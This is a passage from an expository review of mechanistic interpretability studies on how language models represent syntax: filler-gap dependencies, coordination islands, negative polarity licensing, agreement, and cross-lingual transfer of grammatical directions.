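Older networks learned the constraint only partly. Wilcox, Levy and Futrell (2019), in *What Syntactic Structures block Dependencies in RNN Language Models?*, tested two LSTMs on sentences such as *I know what the man bought the painting and at the antique shop*, where a whole conjunct is missing. English speakers find this kind of extraction especially bad. The score was lower than for an ordinary gap in both networks, but it stayed clearly above zero in one.

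Boguraev and Mahowald turned Fergus and colleagues' questions into embedded ones, such as *I know what she baked cookies and won*, and calculated scores for 25 transformers. The correlation between a model's scores and the human ratings ranged from 0.54 to 0.80, so the scores account for 29% to 64% of the variation in the ratings. People had rated the original questions rather than the embedded ones, which may have lowered the correlations slightly.

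The interventions used three small models: the smallest GPT-2, Pythia-410M and Qwen2-0.5B. These are the results for some of the phrases:

| Phrase | Human rating | GPT-2 | Pythia-410M | Qwen2-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| looked down and saw | 6.29 | 6.75 | 5.68 | 4.90 |
| ran out and got | 5.89 | 2.99 | 5.48 | 4.69 |
| drove to the market and bought | 5.24 | 4.29 | 3.13 | 4.66 |
| cooked dinner and read | 2.76 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 1.17 |
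| read a magazine and enrolled in | 2.11 | 1.97 | 1.55 | 1.31 |
| picked strawberries and wrote | 1.89 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 0.59 |

The table overstates how closely the models agree with people. It comes from a set of 16 phrases that Boguraev and Mahowald chose to train directions on, partly because models and people broadly agreed on them.

### Directions from ordinary questions

Boguraev and Mahowald tested whether language models handle coordinated verb phrases with a separate filler-gap mechanism or with the one that Boguraev and colleagues found across ordinary constructions. They trained directions in the residual stream, attention outputs and MLPs on ordinary embedded questions, tested them on coordinated phrases, and subtracted the effects of flipped-label controls.

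The directions also worked on coordinated phrases, with more effect on those from which the model accepted extraction. Boguraev and Mahowald conclude that the models use the same mechanism for both kinds of sentence but block it to varying degrees in coordination.

Some of this gradation follows from how ODDS works. Suppose the base contains *that*, the source contains *what*, and a swap transfers everything that differs between them. ODDS is then

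ln( p(*the*) / p(full stop) ) after *that* + ln( p(full stop) / p(*the*) ) after *what*

This is the wh-licensing score for the same two words, in natural logarithms instead of bits. In the invented example, a complete swap would give an ODDS of 4.9 for *looked down and saw* but only 0.7 for *hates art and loves*. Any direction that transfers only what the model computes will therefore have little effect on phrases with low scores.

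The directions' effect on acceptable phrases is more informative than their weak effect on unacceptable ones. If coordination had a separate mechanism with its own directions, those from ordinary questions should have had little effect on the acceptable phrases. The weak effect on unacceptable phrases is harder to interpret. The model may no longer represent the filler by the second verb, or it may still represent the filler there without using it to predict a gap.

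### A direction for acceptability

Boguraev and Mahowald then looked for what makes a phrase acceptable or unacceptable. They used DAS to train directions that make the model treat an unacceptable phrase like an acceptable one. For example, the base might be *I know what he cooked dinner and read* and the source *I know what he looked down and saw*. They trained on eight phrases of each kind, again with flipped-label controls.

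A direction could succeed at this by separating just these 16 phrases. Boguraev and Mahowald therefore recorded where other phrases fall along it, including ones with intermediate ratings, which should fall in the middle if the direction captures what makes extraction more or less acceptable. The phrases' positions correlated strongly with the models' own wh-licensing scores.

They correlated even more strongly with the human ratings at most word positions. Boguraev and Mahowald see this as a promising sign that models and people process these phrases alike. The result is also slightly odd, because a direction that controls a model's behaviour should follow that behaviour at least as closely as it follows human judgments. This may be because the direction encodes a property of the phrases that affects people's ratings more consistently than it affects the model's predictions.

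Boguraev and Mahowald expected the main effect at the second verb, where it becomes clear whether extraction is possible. The results for Pythia-410M and Qwen2-0.5B largely matched this, as swaps had weak effects before the last position. In GPT-2, swaps were already effective at the words after the first verb, such as *down* or *dinner*, and stayed effective up to the second verb.

The early effects in GPT-2 are possible because the first verb phrase is a strong clue to whether extraction is acceptable. Boguraev and Mahowald trained a simple classifier on GloVe vectors, which represent each word without its sentence context, and tested it on each of the 16 phrases in turn. It identified the acceptable phrases with 75% accuracy from the first verb alone and 100% from the whole first verb phrase. GPT-2 could therefore predict early whether a gap is likely after the second verb.

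### Two uses of "and"

To find out what one of these directions encodes, Boguraev and Mahowald chose GPT-2's residual stream after layer 6, at the word *and*, where the effect was 5.03 after subtracting the control. They took 100,000 random eight-token chunks of text from Project Gutenberg, a collection of mostly old books, and calculated each chunk's position along the direction. They did this for five random starts, aligned the directions' signs, and averaged the positions.

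In many of the chunks nearest the acceptable phrases, *and* joins two verb phrases, as in *crept up and stolen* or *look up and see*. Near the unacceptable phrases, *and* mostly joins nouns, as in *meat and bread* or *books and papers*. Other words seem to follow the same pattern. *To* appears near the acceptable phrases, as in *reached down to catch*, while *or* and *nor* appear near the unacceptable ones.

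Boguraev and Mahowald propose that GPT-2 represents two uses of *and*, one that adds things together like a logical operator and one that relates events through sequence or purpose. The second use resembles Ross's paraphrase with *to buy*, but they see a gradual difference in the meaning of *and*, whereas Ross saw a categorical difference in structure. Their proposal also fits the linguist Andrew Kehler's view that extraction is possible when one event follows or causes the other, but not when the two are parallel.

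Boguraev and Mahowald call this analysis qualitative and noisy because it relies on reading the top chunks and seeing what they have in common. DAS only had to separate two sets of phrases, so it could have used any property that differs between them. Boguraev and Mahowald say they cannot rule out that it used transitivity, meaning whether the first verb has an object.

Transitivity perfectly separates the two sets of training phrases. All eight unacceptable phrases have an object in the first conjunct (*baked cookies*, *played soccer*, *read a magazine*), and none of the eight acceptable ones do (*looked down*, *woke up*, *went home*). The presence of a word like *down*, *up* or *back* right before *and* is an even simpler cue that works almost as well, since seven of the acceptable phrases have one and none of the unacceptable ones do.

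Some of the top chunks fit these simpler explanations better than the two uses of *and*. On the acceptable side, these include *walking back and forth*, *up and down*, *to and fro* and *went in and out*. Here *and* joins two adverbs and expresses neither a purpose nor a sequence of separate events, but the word before it resembles those in the acceptable training phrases. In another chunk on that side, *I think we're in for a*, *for* is part of an idiom. *He went and hid* is better evidence for the proposal, though *went* has no object either.

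Transitivity only partly explains how people judge these questions. In Fergus and Goldberg's 96 sentences, people rated questions higher when the first verb had no object. After the researchers controlled for this and for how common the first verb phrase is, a small single-event effect remained (0.11 to 0.17 standard deviations, against 0.45 to 0.61 for transitivity). A direction that tracks transitivity could therefore be a real part of how GPT-2 handles extraction, even if it is unrelated to the meaning of *and*.

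Phrases that separate the two properties would make a better test. Ross's examples are useful here because *what he went to the store and bought* and *what he went to the store and has bought* are the same up to and including *and*, so GPT-2's activation at *and* is identical in both. If GPT-2 predicts a gap only in the version without *has*, something after *and* must also affect extraction.

### What blocking could mean

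The word "blocking" could describe two different mechanisms. One possibility is that there is only the filler variable, which has less effect in some phrases for reasons specific to their words. The other is a second variable that gates the first. In a small causal model, this would be

GAP_EXPECTED = FILLER_PRESENT × EXTRACTABLE

where EXTRACTABLE ranges from 0 to 1. With a value of 0.2, a filler would have a fifth of its normal effect.

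Low wh-licensing scores are compatible with both explanations, but they rule out the simpler one that some verbs make an object much more likely. Such a preference would shift the odds of *the* against a full stop by the same amount after *what* and *that*, so it would cancel out of the score.

The acceptability directions are some evidence for a gate, since a single coordinate changes the models' predictions and also orders phrases outside the training set. But a gate should have no effect without a filler, so swapping EXTRACTABLE into *I know that he cooked dinner and read*, where FILLER_PRESENT is 0, should leave the models' predictions unchanged. If the swap makes a full stop more likely in that sentence too, the direction encodes a general expectation that the sentence will end.

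A gate could stop attention heads from copying the filler's information to the second verb, or it could stop later layers from using the information once it is copied. Measuring the filler coordinate at the second verb would help distinguish these, because the coordinate should be nearly the same after *what* as after *that* if heads do not copy the information. In either case the gate would probably have to be selective, as with *after* clauses. In the LSTMs that Wilcox, Levy and Futrell tested, coordination did not weaken the expectation of *his* over *her* after *The fireman knows they talked about the football game and*.

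## Negative polarity, gender and other agreement: which phenomena share machinery

The seven filler-gap constructions rely on the same few attention heads in Pythia-1B, so this textbook category corresponds to a shared mechanism in the model. The same may not be true of negative polarity items (NPIs) such as *any* and *ever*, because the words and sentence types that license them vary widely, and a language model could handle each of these contexts separately.

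### What the licensing contexts have in common

Negation is the standard licensor of negative polarity items, as in *She does not drink milk anymore*. *BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) also lists near-negative adverbs such as *hardly*, questions (*Does she ever drink milk?*), conditionals, comparatives, superlatives and *only*.

The best-known attempt to unify the contexts that allow words like *any* uses downward entailment. A position in a sentence is downward entailing if replacing a general term there with a more specific one keeps the sentence true. *Mary didn't eat cookies* implies *Mary didn't eat chocolate cookies*, and *Mary didn't eat any cookies* is grammatical. Without the negation, the implication fails and *Mary ate any cookies* is ungrammatical.

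Whether *any* is acceptable depends on its position as well as the licensor. *Every student left* implies *Every tall student left*, so *Every student with any sense left* is acceptable. But *Every student ate cookies* does not imply *Every student ate chocolate cookies*, and *Every student ate any cookies* is unacceptable.

*Do Language Models Understand Anything?* (2018) gives *most* as an exception, a word that licenses negative polarity items (NPIs) but is not downward entailing. It also describes a rival theory, in which NPIs need a context that leaves open whether the clause is true, as in *Ann doubts that Bill ate any fish*. *Language Modelling as a Multi-Task Problem* (2021) mentions a third theory, based on marking scope.

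NPIs also differ from one another. According to Güven and colleagues, *either* needs real negation, *anymore* also accepts near-negative words, and *ever* accepts many more contexts. Knowing that a context licenses *ever* is therefore not enough to rule out *Does she drink milk either?*

### How negation reaches the NPI

Arora and colleagues followed one NPI task through the training of Pythia-1B. *No athlete that loved the ministers has landed* can continue with *any*, but with *The* as the first word it needs *some*. In the fully trained model, the information about negation moves to *that* in the early layers, to *has* in the middle layers and to *landed* in the later layers. DAS showed these steps appearing one after another:

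| Training step | What changes |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | Swaps work at the first word, in all but the last layer, and at the main verb |
| 2,000 | The auxiliary *has* becomes important in the middle layers, and the first word now matters only in early layers |
| 3,000 | *That* becomes another intermediate stop |

In the filler-gap task, the intermediate stops also appeared later than the direct route, but the stop at the main verb appeared only after step 10,000.

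The NPI task has only one licensor, so a direction that encodes "the sentence began with *no*" would work as well as one that encodes a general licensing context. Researchers need to compare several licensors to tell the two apart.

### One property or several routes

Jumelet, Denić and colleagues (2021), in *Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing*, made this comparison in two-layer LSTMs they trained on about 90 million words of Wikipedia. They used nine contexts, each with a licensing and a non-licensing version, and trained a linear probe on the network's state just before the NPI to distinguish the two versions. The probe was 97% accurate when its training data included all nine contexts.

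They then trained the probe on eight contexts and tested it on the ninth. They also trained new LSTMs on text from which they had removed NPIs in one context, and checked whether these networks still gave NPIs a higher probability in the licensing version:

| Context | Licensing / non-licensing | Probe on left-out context | NPI accuracy, normal training | NPI accuracy, NPIs removed from this context |
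|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adverb | rarely / sometimes | 93% | 88% | 81% |
| Conditional | if / while | 81% | 80% | 65% |
| Negative determiner | no / some | 97% | 93% | 89% |
| Sentence negation | not / really | 91% | 82% | 69% |
| *Only* | only / even | 94% | 84% | 74% |
| Quantifier | every / some | 78% | 79% | 69% |
| Embedded question | wonder whether / say that | 93% | 85% | 83% |
| Simple question | did the boy / the boy did | 80% | 72% | 68% |
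| Superlative | oldest / old | 66% | 76% | 72% |

The LSTMs therefore encode many of the contexts similarly and can extend NPIs to a context that had none in training. Accuracy fell in every context, so the models also rely partly on which words occur together.

Jumelet and colleagues connected the probe to the network's predictions by comparing its direction with the output weights for each of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary. When they ranked the words by similarity to the probe, the median rank of 11 NPIs was 9. In LSTMs trained without any NPIs, a probe still separated the two kinds of context with 95% accuracy, which suggests that the original probe had learned more than to detect that an NPI was likely.

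The shared property might not be downward entailment, though. Jumelet and colleagues leave open whether the networks learn which inferences are valid or something else these contexts share. They count questions as downward entailing, but *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, by Kumon and Yanaka, gives questions as an example of a licensing context that is not downward entailing.

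Kumon and Yanaka found no uniform mechanism in Pythia-1B. They patched activations in eight contexts, most of them the same as those above. *Some* is often grammatical where *any* is, so they measured how the probability of the NPI itself changes:

ODDS = ln( p(*any*) in the licensing sentence / p(*any*) in the other ) before the swap + ln( p(*any*) in the other / p(*any*) in the licensing sentence ) after it

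If *any* has a probability of 0.04 with the licensor and 0.002 without it, a complete swap scores ln 20 + ln 20, or about 6.

The highest-scoring components differed between contexts. With *no*, some of the important attention outputs were in earlier layers, so the information reached the last word sooner. For conditionals and superlatives, different attention and MLP outputs mattered most at the last word. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that the model must combine grammar and meaning differently in each context. Models may commonly move information about negation in early layers, since *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports that early attention layers in Llama-3.1-8B copy *not* to the end of the phrase it negates.

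The contrast between NPIs and filler-gap dependencies may be smaller than it sounds. Kumon and Yanaka compare the patterns by eye and describe the NPI trend as only "slightly different". Their filler-gap sentences are also more similar in structure, with a filler followed by *the*, a noun and a verb. The NPI sentences range from *No patient have liked* to *These are all of the students who showed*, so some of the variation may come from sentence structure and distance.

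The two studies may disagree because they used different models, different methods, or both. An LSTM must keep all the information it will use later in one running state, which may encourage a common encoding. A transformer can attend to the licensor from any later position, and can use different heads for different licensors.

But the probe tests whether the model represents the contexts similarly just before the NPI, while patching tests which components produce that similarity. Different components could produce the same direction, just as different heads could mark the presence of a filler in the same way. At the last layer, the contexts almost have to share some direction, because the model can make *any* more likely only by moving the activation along the output weights for *any*, relative to those for other words. A better test would train a direction on seven contexts in the middle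 layers of Pythia-1B and try it on the eighth. Kumon and Yanaka trained DAS directions only for filler-gap dependencies.

Good performance does not settle the question either. All 12 multilingual models that Güven and colleagues tested were over 98% accurate on English NPIs, while a 5-gram model reached 62%. Güven and colleagues cite DeCarlo and colleagues (2023) as finding that models learn NPIs with few licensing contexts better than flexible ones like *any*, which would fit models learning each NPI separately. But in Güven and colleagues' own data, this relationship was significant in only one of the 12 models.

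### Different kinds of agreement

A verb agrees with its subject, a determiner with its noun (*this dog*, *these dogs*), and a pronoun such as *himself* with the word it refers to. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) asked whether these types of agreement share units (single entries of the residual stream). They studied seven open models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, using BLiMP, a benchmark with 1,000 sentence pairs for each of 67 phenomena.

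For each phenomenon, they recorded activations at the last token of the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, then selected the 1% of units whose activation size differed most reliably between the two sets. When they did this separately for two halves of the data, 63 to 95% of the selected units were the same, compared with 1% expected by chance.

On average, phenomena within determiner-noun agreement shared 69% of their units, compared with 40% for subject-verb agreement and 23% for pronouns. The overlap between these three types was 15 to 23%, while the overlap between agreement and other phenomena was 6 to 8%. The phenomena that BLiMP groups under quantifiers shared few units with one another, although each had a consistent set of its own.

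Setting a phenomenon's units to zero lowered accuracy on it by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. The drop ranged from 0.8 points in DeepSeek to 20.9 in Gemma. When the researchers set the units to an average value instead, accuracy fell by 7.9 points for the selected units and 5.8 for random ones, so the gap shrank from about 6 points to 2. The effect on accuracy is therefore much less specific than one might expect from the overlap figures.

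These experiments also remove each phenomenon's own units. They do not show whether removing the units for subject-verb agreement harms pronoun agreement, which would directly test for shared machinery. Kryvosheieva and colleagues call their analyses primarily correlational for this reason.

Some of the overlap may have little to do with agreement. In a control, the researchers replaced a noun or verb with one of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but not the grammar. The units that responded to this change overlapped with the agreement units by 13%, only slightly less than the lowest overlap between two types of agreement. The last token also comes after any error, so the units may be responding to the error instead of carrying number to the verb.

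Two grammatical features can use the same units but lie along different directions. For example, if number lies along (1, 1)/√2 and gender along (1, −1)/√2, both features use both units, but a swap along one direction leaves the other feature unchanged. Directions for number and gender seem to be largely separate. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, number directions had less effect on gender agreement and filler-gap dependencies than on number in other languages. Models could therefore share some machinery between types of agreement while representing their values separately.

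Kryvosheieva and colleagues also found that several types of agreement were among the most coherent categories in Gemma for Russian and Chinese. The units for English agreement overlapped by 10% with those for Russian, but by only 2% with those for Chinese. Chinese agreement includes matching a noun with a classifier, a word that depends on properties such as the shape of the object, so the label "agreement" covers quite different rules. Across 57 languages, the overlap for subject-verb agreement was larger between languages with more similar grammar.

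Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, found more sharing by looking for directions instead of units. They took the difference in means between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences for one BLiMP phenomenon and used it to classify sentences for another. This beat a shuffled-label control in 94% of combinations in Llama-3.1-8B, but in only 8% in the smallest Pythia model. Accuracy averaged 7 points higher within a category of phenomena than across categories.

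A model could have a general direction for "this sentence contains an error" and still use a separate mechanism for each phenomenon, because the mechanisms could all write to that direction. Li and Kim did not intervene on the direction, so their result does not show whether the models use it to predict words.

### Amplifying the filler-gap heads

Kumon and Yanaka tested more directly whether phenomena share machinery, using the three attention heads identified by patching for filler-gap dependencies in Pythia-1B. They multiplied the heads' outputs by 0.8, 1.5 or 2 and measured accuracy on BLiMP. They used only sentence pairs with equal numbers of tokens, since length affects a sentence's total probability.

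Amplifying the heads improved accuracy on filler-gap sentences or left it unchanged, usually where it was already near the maximum. It also helped with types of gap not used to find the heads, such as subject gaps. But accuracy also rose for islands, NPIs, quantifiers and binding (what words like *himself* can refer to). Subject-verb agreement improved only in sentences with an attractor in a prepositional phrase or relative clause.

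In Gemma 3 1B, amplifying the filler-gap heads by 1.5 raised accuracy on HANS from 52.3% to 54.9%. HANS tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another when relying on shared words would give the wrong answer.

Kumon and Yanaka suggest that the heads may capture hierarchical structure in general, such as which earlier phrase belongs with the current word. This would explain why agreement improved only with attractors, where the nearest noun is misleading. But amplifying any heads that bring in information from distant words might have the same effect. Kumon and Yanaka report no comparison with other heads, which matters because in Timkey and Linzen's experiment on GPT-2, random heads sometimes had larger effects than the chosen ones.

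The heads could also carry several specific variables in their 256 dimensions, such as a filler along one direction and number or negation along others. Multiplying the whole output would amplify all of these variables, but patching with filler-gap sentences would show only the filler, because that is the main difference between the two inputs.

The three filler-gap heads are at most a minor direct route for number, because the main one is the layer-13 head that Yao and colleagues identified. They might still help at earlier words, for example by marking which noun is the subject. Amplifying only the filler direction inside each head, and then only the other 255 dimensions, would show which part improves agreement. If the filler direction alone improved it, that direction would have to encode something more general than the presence of a filler, since some of these agreement sentences have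 no filler.

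## Transfer of grammatical subspaces between languages

A model that handles several languages could encode grammatical number once for all of them, or separately for each. To find out, researchers train a direction in one language and swap values along it in another. For example, they might train it on the English pair *The man near the cabinet* and *The men near the cabinet*, then apply it to an Italian base, *L'uomo vicino alla tavola*, and an Italian source, *Gli uomini vicino alla tavola*. If the model then prefers *sono* ("are") to *è* ("is") after the singular subject, the English direction also controls Italian agreement.

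A positive result means that singular and plural Italian sentences differ along the English direction, and that later layers use this difference to choose an Italian verb. As with the filler-gap constructions, different attention heads could still write to this direction in each language. The two languages could even place plural at opposite ends of the direction, because the swapped value comes from an Italian sentence. Steering is more informative about whether the ends match, because it adds the same vector in both languages. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that an English number direction controls Spanish verbs in Gemma 2B.

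Partial transfer is harder to interpret. Suppose number lies along (1, 0) in English and (0.6, 0.8) in Italian, and later layers respond to number along each language's own direction. In an Italian sentence, a swap along the English direction transfers 0.6 of the difference between singular and plural. That part affects the verb at 0.6 of the usual strength, so the total effect is 0.36 of a complete swap. This could mean that Italian combines a shared encoding of number with one of its own, or that the two languages have separate but similar directions.

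### Shared neurons and shared features

Earlier studies compared the components that matter in each language. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (Mueller, Xia and Linzen, 2022) applied Finlayson and colleagues' single-neuron method to agreement in English, French, German, Dutch and Finnish, and compared the 30 neurons with the largest effects in each language.

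In XGLM, a left-to-right model with 564 million parameters, these neurons overlapped between languages significantly more than expected by chance for every sentence type, though most were specific to one language. In multilingual BERT (mBERT), the overlap was mostly not significant. Shared vocabulary may explain some of the overlap. It was most prominent between English and French, which share many words. Even within English, the overlap was smaller when Mueller and colleagues compared sentences with different nouns and verbs.

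In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. They trained probes on activations from Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B for concepts such as number, gender and tense in 23 languages, then found the 32 features with the most influence on each probe. For some concepts, up to half of these features were the same across languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender.

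In Llama, removing every feature that mattered in at least two languages cut the probes' average accuracy to 61%, which Brinkmann and colleagues describe as near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features cut it to 64%. The probes therefore depend on shared features, but the model itself may not. To test this, they changed single features while Llama translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the number, gender or tense of the translation, but it failed for some concepts, and it usually required setting the feature far above its normal values. Some features that strongly affected a probe had little effect on the text.

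The autoencoders learned their features mainly from English text, which may make languages appear to share more features than they do. For instance, the autoencoders would have been unlikely to learn a feature that exists only in Korean.

### Three phenomena in fifteen languages

In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai, Mahowald and Steuer ran the transfer test with DAS. They covered fifteen languages, though not every phenomenon exists in a comparable form in all of them:

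| Phenomenon | Languages | English pair | Italian pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb number | 12 | *The man / The men* near the cabinet (is / are) | *L'uomo / Gli uomini* vicino alla tavola (è / sono) |
| Pronoun gender | 13 | *James / Mary* lied because (he / she) | *Mario / Maria* rise perché (lui / lei) |
| Object filler-gap | 7 | I know *that / what* she saw (the / full stop) | So *che / cosa* lei vide (il / full stop) |

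Two of the four models, mGPT (1.3 billion parameters) and Tiny Aya (3.4 billion), were designed to be multilingual. The other two, the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2, were not, but they also handle many languages. The models were at least 90% accurate on 115 of the 128 combinations of model, language and phenomenon. The researchers trained a one-dimensional subspace for each language at every layer and at three positions per sentence, for a total of nearly 10,000 directions.

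They then tested each direction on the same phenomenon in every other language and divided its MAX ODDS there by its MAX ODDS in its own language. Transfer was significantly stronger than in both controls (arbitrary answer words and other grammatical phenomena) at every position, for all three phenomena and in all four models. The information also followed a similar path in different languages, from the early words in early layers to the last word in late layers.

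This is good evidence that the languages' encodings are related, but beating the controls does not show how much they share.

### Similarity between languages

Transfer between languages in the same family, such as Spanish and Italian, was significantly stronger than transfer to all languages in only 13 of 36 comparisons, seven for number, six for gender and none for filler-gap dependencies. The researchers also grouped languages by their patterns of transfer and measured how well the groups matched families, on a scale where 1 means tight family clusters and negative scores mean that languages are closer to other families. For number, the scores ranged from −0.23 to 0.24.

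Language families are defined by common ancestry, which is only a rough guide to present-day grammar. Bulgarian and Romanian both attach the definite article to the end of the noun, although Bulgarian is Slavic and Romanian is Romance. Russian is also Slavic but has no articles. German and Dutch put the verb at the end of an embedded clause, while English, which is also Germanic, does not.

Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues therefore used a measure of typological distance, which compares languages by their grammatical features. They fitted a regression that predicts MAX ODDS from this distance, the model's size and the interaction of the two. The table shows how much MAX ODDS changes when the distance increases by one standard deviation:

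| Phenomenon | First position | Second position | Last position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb number | −0.58 | −0.56 | −0.43 |
| Pronoun gender | −0.46 | −0.32 | −0.50 |
| Object filler-gap | −0.54 | −0.78 | −1.04 |

All nine coefficients are significant, so transfer is weaker between languages with less similar grammar. The regression may include pairs of each language with itself, at a distance of zero. If so, these pairs make the slopes steeper, because directions work best in their own language. This would matter most for filler-gap dependencies, which have especially high scores within a language and cover only seven languages.

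Model size had no significant effect of its own. The researchers had expected more sharing in smaller models, which have less room for separate encodings. Four models are too few to rule out such an effect, especially since they also differ in training data. Distance mattered slightly more in larger models, but only at three of the nine positions.

The significance levels for typological distance are probably too optimistic. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (Rahbar, 2026) shows how much significance can depend on whether a test counts languages or pairs of languages. The study used directions in XGLM-1.7B that distinguish sentences with correct agreement from sentences with agreement errors. In 223 of 272 language pairs, adding one language's direction while the model processed the other language strengthened the model's preference for the correct sentence more than adding random directions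 did. This advantage shrank with typological distance, with p = 0.0006 if the 272 pairs are treated as independent. But the pairs come from only 17 languages, and p was 0.155 when the test used languages as the unit.

Rahbar also trained a probe in each language. The probes transferred less well between distant languages, and this result held when languages were the unit of analysis. But the probes for the most distant languages also did worse in their own languages. Those for Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic did no better there than guessing, so they had learned nothing that could transfer.

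The regression by Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues partly avoids both problems. It gives each language two averages, one as a training language and one as a test language, so a language whose directions are generally weak should not distort the slope. But it treats the remaining variation in each language pair as independent, so Spanish to Russian and Portuguese to Russian count as two comparisons even though they are nearly the same. Shuffling the language labels, as Rahbar does, would show how much of the evidence remains once this overlap is accounted for.

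Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared agreement units across languages in Gemma, and their results give the pattern some independent support. The overlap between languages ranged from 72% for Serbo-Croatian and Czech to none for pairs such as Tamil and Breton. But the link between overlap and grammatical similarity is also based on language pairs, in this case 1,586.

Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues found little evidence in mGPT that mechanisms transfer from languages with more training data to those with less, although the study of English filler-gap constructions had suggested such transfer from frequent constructions to rarer ones. Languages whose directions transferred well also tended to receive transfer well, and the researchers call them hubs. How strongly a language acted as a hub correlated more with its average similarity to the other languages (0.59 to 0.85) than with its share of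 the training data (0.20 to 0.72). The correlation with similarity adds little to the regression, because if transfer depends on similarity, a language that resembles many others will automatically be a hub.

### Grammar or translation

The sentences in different languages are close translations, so a direction might transfer because the model represents *men* and *hombres* as the same word. *It's not Greek to mBERT* (Gonen, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) gives evidence that models align words in this way. When mBERT was asked to fill in the translation of an English word, its first choice was right 45% of the time, although it had not been trained to translate. A simpler method, shifting the word's vector from one language to another, was right 11% of the time, so only part of this knowledge is in a linear form.

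Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues doubt that translation explains their results, partly because number directions also work with new answers and so do more than link English *are* to Italian *sono*. But the subjects are still translations of one another. For filler-gap dependencies, transfer to new answers was significantly better than transfer to arbitrary words in only 4 of 12 comparisons.

Their other reason, that word translations should not transfer better between languages with similar grammar, is weak because such languages also tend to have more related words. The researchers found that typological distance correlates with the proportion of related words and with how many tokens two languages share. A direction based on vocabulary could therefore show the same gradual decline in transfer. But shared tokens cannot fully explain the transfer, since it also exceeded the controls between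 languages with different scripts.

A better argument that the direction encodes number is that a single direction has to work for many nouns. If *men* is aligned with *hombres* and *women* with *mujeres*, plural number is the main feature that the plural nouns share and the singular ones lack. The translation account is more plausible for filler-gap dependencies, where the inputs always differ in the same two words, such as *that* and *what*. The direction could then encode which of these words, or their translations, occurred, rather than whether a filler needs a gap. To separate the two accounts, researchers could train directions on one set of English nouns and test them on Italian nouns that are not translations of that set. For fillers, they could train on *what* and test on relative clauses in another language.

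### Languages the test leaves out

All twelve languages in the number test and all seven in the filler-gap test are Indo-European. Chinese, Japanese and Korean appear only in the gender test, where a name or title shows whether to expect *he* or *she*. That choice depends more on knowing who the person is than on grammar, since *James lied because she told him to* is also grammatical. The study therefore provides no evidence that directions for number or fillers transfer to languages outside the Indo-European family.

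Negation does transfer between more distant languages. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) computed a negation vector for English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese by averaging the difference between negative and positive sentences in each language. They added or subtracted this vector while six models with 1 to 12 billion parameters translated a sentence. The English vector added a negation in 48 to 100% of cases and removed one in 77 to 99%, depending on the model and the language of the original sentence. But negation involves meaning as well as grammar, and they added the vector at two to six times its natural size. Most of the translations were into English, so a vector that affects only how models negate English sentences might explain part of the transfer.

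The transfer test for number is impossible in a language whose verbs never change with the subject, because the same next word is correct for both the base and the source. Gidi and colleagues measured how much each attention head raises the probability of the expected verb form, which works even if that form is the same for every subject. Their prompts contain a verb, a request for its present tense and a final pronoun.

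The important heads were much more similar between two languages with agreement than between a language with agreement and one without. In languages without agreement, these heads also paid less attention to the pronoun (18% of their total attention, compared with 29% in languages with agreement). English verbs change only in the third person singular, and the important heads in English were more similar to those in languages with full agreement for third person singular subjects than for other subjects. Models therefore seem to share these heads across languages mainly where the grammar requires agreement, although similar heads do not guarantee a common direction.

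Some languages have more than two values for number. Arabic has a dual, a separate form for exactly two, and Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues note that it could disrupt transfer from English. An English number direction only has to separate one from more than one, so the Arabic dual might fall with the plural or between singular and plural.

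## Whether the located variables match linguistic theory

Researchers name the variables in these experiments after textbook categories, such as number or the presence of a filler. Nearly all linguists accept that English has both, but they disagree about how the grammar represents them, for example about whether *what* in *I know what the lion ate* has moved there from after *ate*. A direction that functions as FILLER_PRESENT may fit several competing theories equally well, so its value as evidence depends on which results each theory rules out.

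### What each theory predicts

In Noam Chomsky's *On Wh-Movement* (1977), a filler starts where the gap is and moves to the front, leaving a silent trace. Chomsky extended this analysis from questions to relative clauses, clefts and topicalization. Where there is no audible question word, a silent one moves instead. A filler that moves a long way does so in steps, stopping at the start of each clause.

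The steps also account for some islands, as Kobzeva, Arehalli and colleagues explain in *Learning filler-gap dependencies with neural language models* (2025). Under Chomsky's Subjacency condition, a single step in English can cross only one noun phrase or clause boundary. *That was the book that I wondered whether he had read* is bad in English because *whether* fills the place where the filler would stop, so the filler would have to leave two clauses in one step.

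Gerald Gazdar's phrase structure grammar, from the early 1980s, has no movement. Instead, a feature such as "missing a noun phrase" marks every phrase on the path from the filler to the gap. This also accounts for coordination, because *and* can only join phrases of the same category. In *what he baked and ate*, both verb phrases are missing an object, but in the ungrammatical *what he hates art and loves*, only the second is.

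Jonathan Ginzburg and Ivan Sag's *Interrogative Investigations* (2001) keeps this feature but arranges constructions in a hierarchy. Each construction inherits general properties from the types above it and adds its own, such as the inverted word order of *Who did the man like*. In Adele Goldberg's usage-based construction grammar, constructions are pairings of form and function that speakers learn from use. On her account, speakers generalise from similar examples and resist extraction from phrases that present background information.

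Some theories of agreement have a rule that copies number from the subject to the verb. In others, both words carry a number feature, and the two features must match.

| Theory | Intervention result that would fit | Result that would not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | One direction works for every construction, and again at the start of each clause before the gap | Each construction has an unrelated direction |
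| Feature passing | One direction works at every phrase on the path to the gap | Swaps work only at the filler and right before the gap |
| Construction inheritance | Constructions with more properties in common show stronger transfer | Transfer has nothing to do with shared properties |
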